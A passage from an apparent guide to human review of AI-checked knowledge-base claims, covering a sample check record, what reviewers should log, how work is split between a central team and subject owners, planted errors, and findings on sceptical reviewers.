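| Date and time taken | 14 September 2026, 6 minutes |
| Evidence | Section 3 of the refund policy in force on 30 March 2026, with the sentence quoted |
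| Verdict | Contradicted: the policy gives 14 days |
| Model's verdict | Supported |
| Change | "30 days" became "14 days" |
| Reason for the check | Ranked, random or planted |

The last field separates the random checks from the others. Recording the time taken helps improve the next week's priorities. A "no evidence" verdict needs a list of the places the reviewer searched, so the next person can look elsewhere.

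The date of the check should be recorded separately from the last-modified date. The checksum shows whether the article has changed since the check, and any claims affected by a change need to be checked again. The reviewer's name should not replace the author's, even if the author is still listed as "unknown".

### Who should check

The people who own a subject, such as the finance department for refunds, know the rules but have other work. A central team can learn the procedure, work through the queue at a steady pace and manage the planted errors. Results from Beck and colleagues suggest that the central team could check for copying mistakes and leave entries that require knowledge of the rules to the subject's owners. Their participants, who were not specialists, caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits and about 77% of values copied from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of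 errors that they had to apply the rules of emissions reporting to see.

A central team should therefore check prices, dates, identifiers and quotations against their sources, and owners should check policies, procedures and explanations of causes. Expertise doesn't protect owners from automation bias or the low-prevalence effect, so they need the hidden verdicts and planted errors too. Each request to an owner should have a deadline. If the owner misses it, the company should quarantine the entry if it could do serious harm.

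The company might choose people who are sceptical of AI for the central team. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, more sceptical participants were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong values. A bonus for the top 10% made no meaningful difference. Sceptics also rejected more correct values, which adds to the second reader's work.
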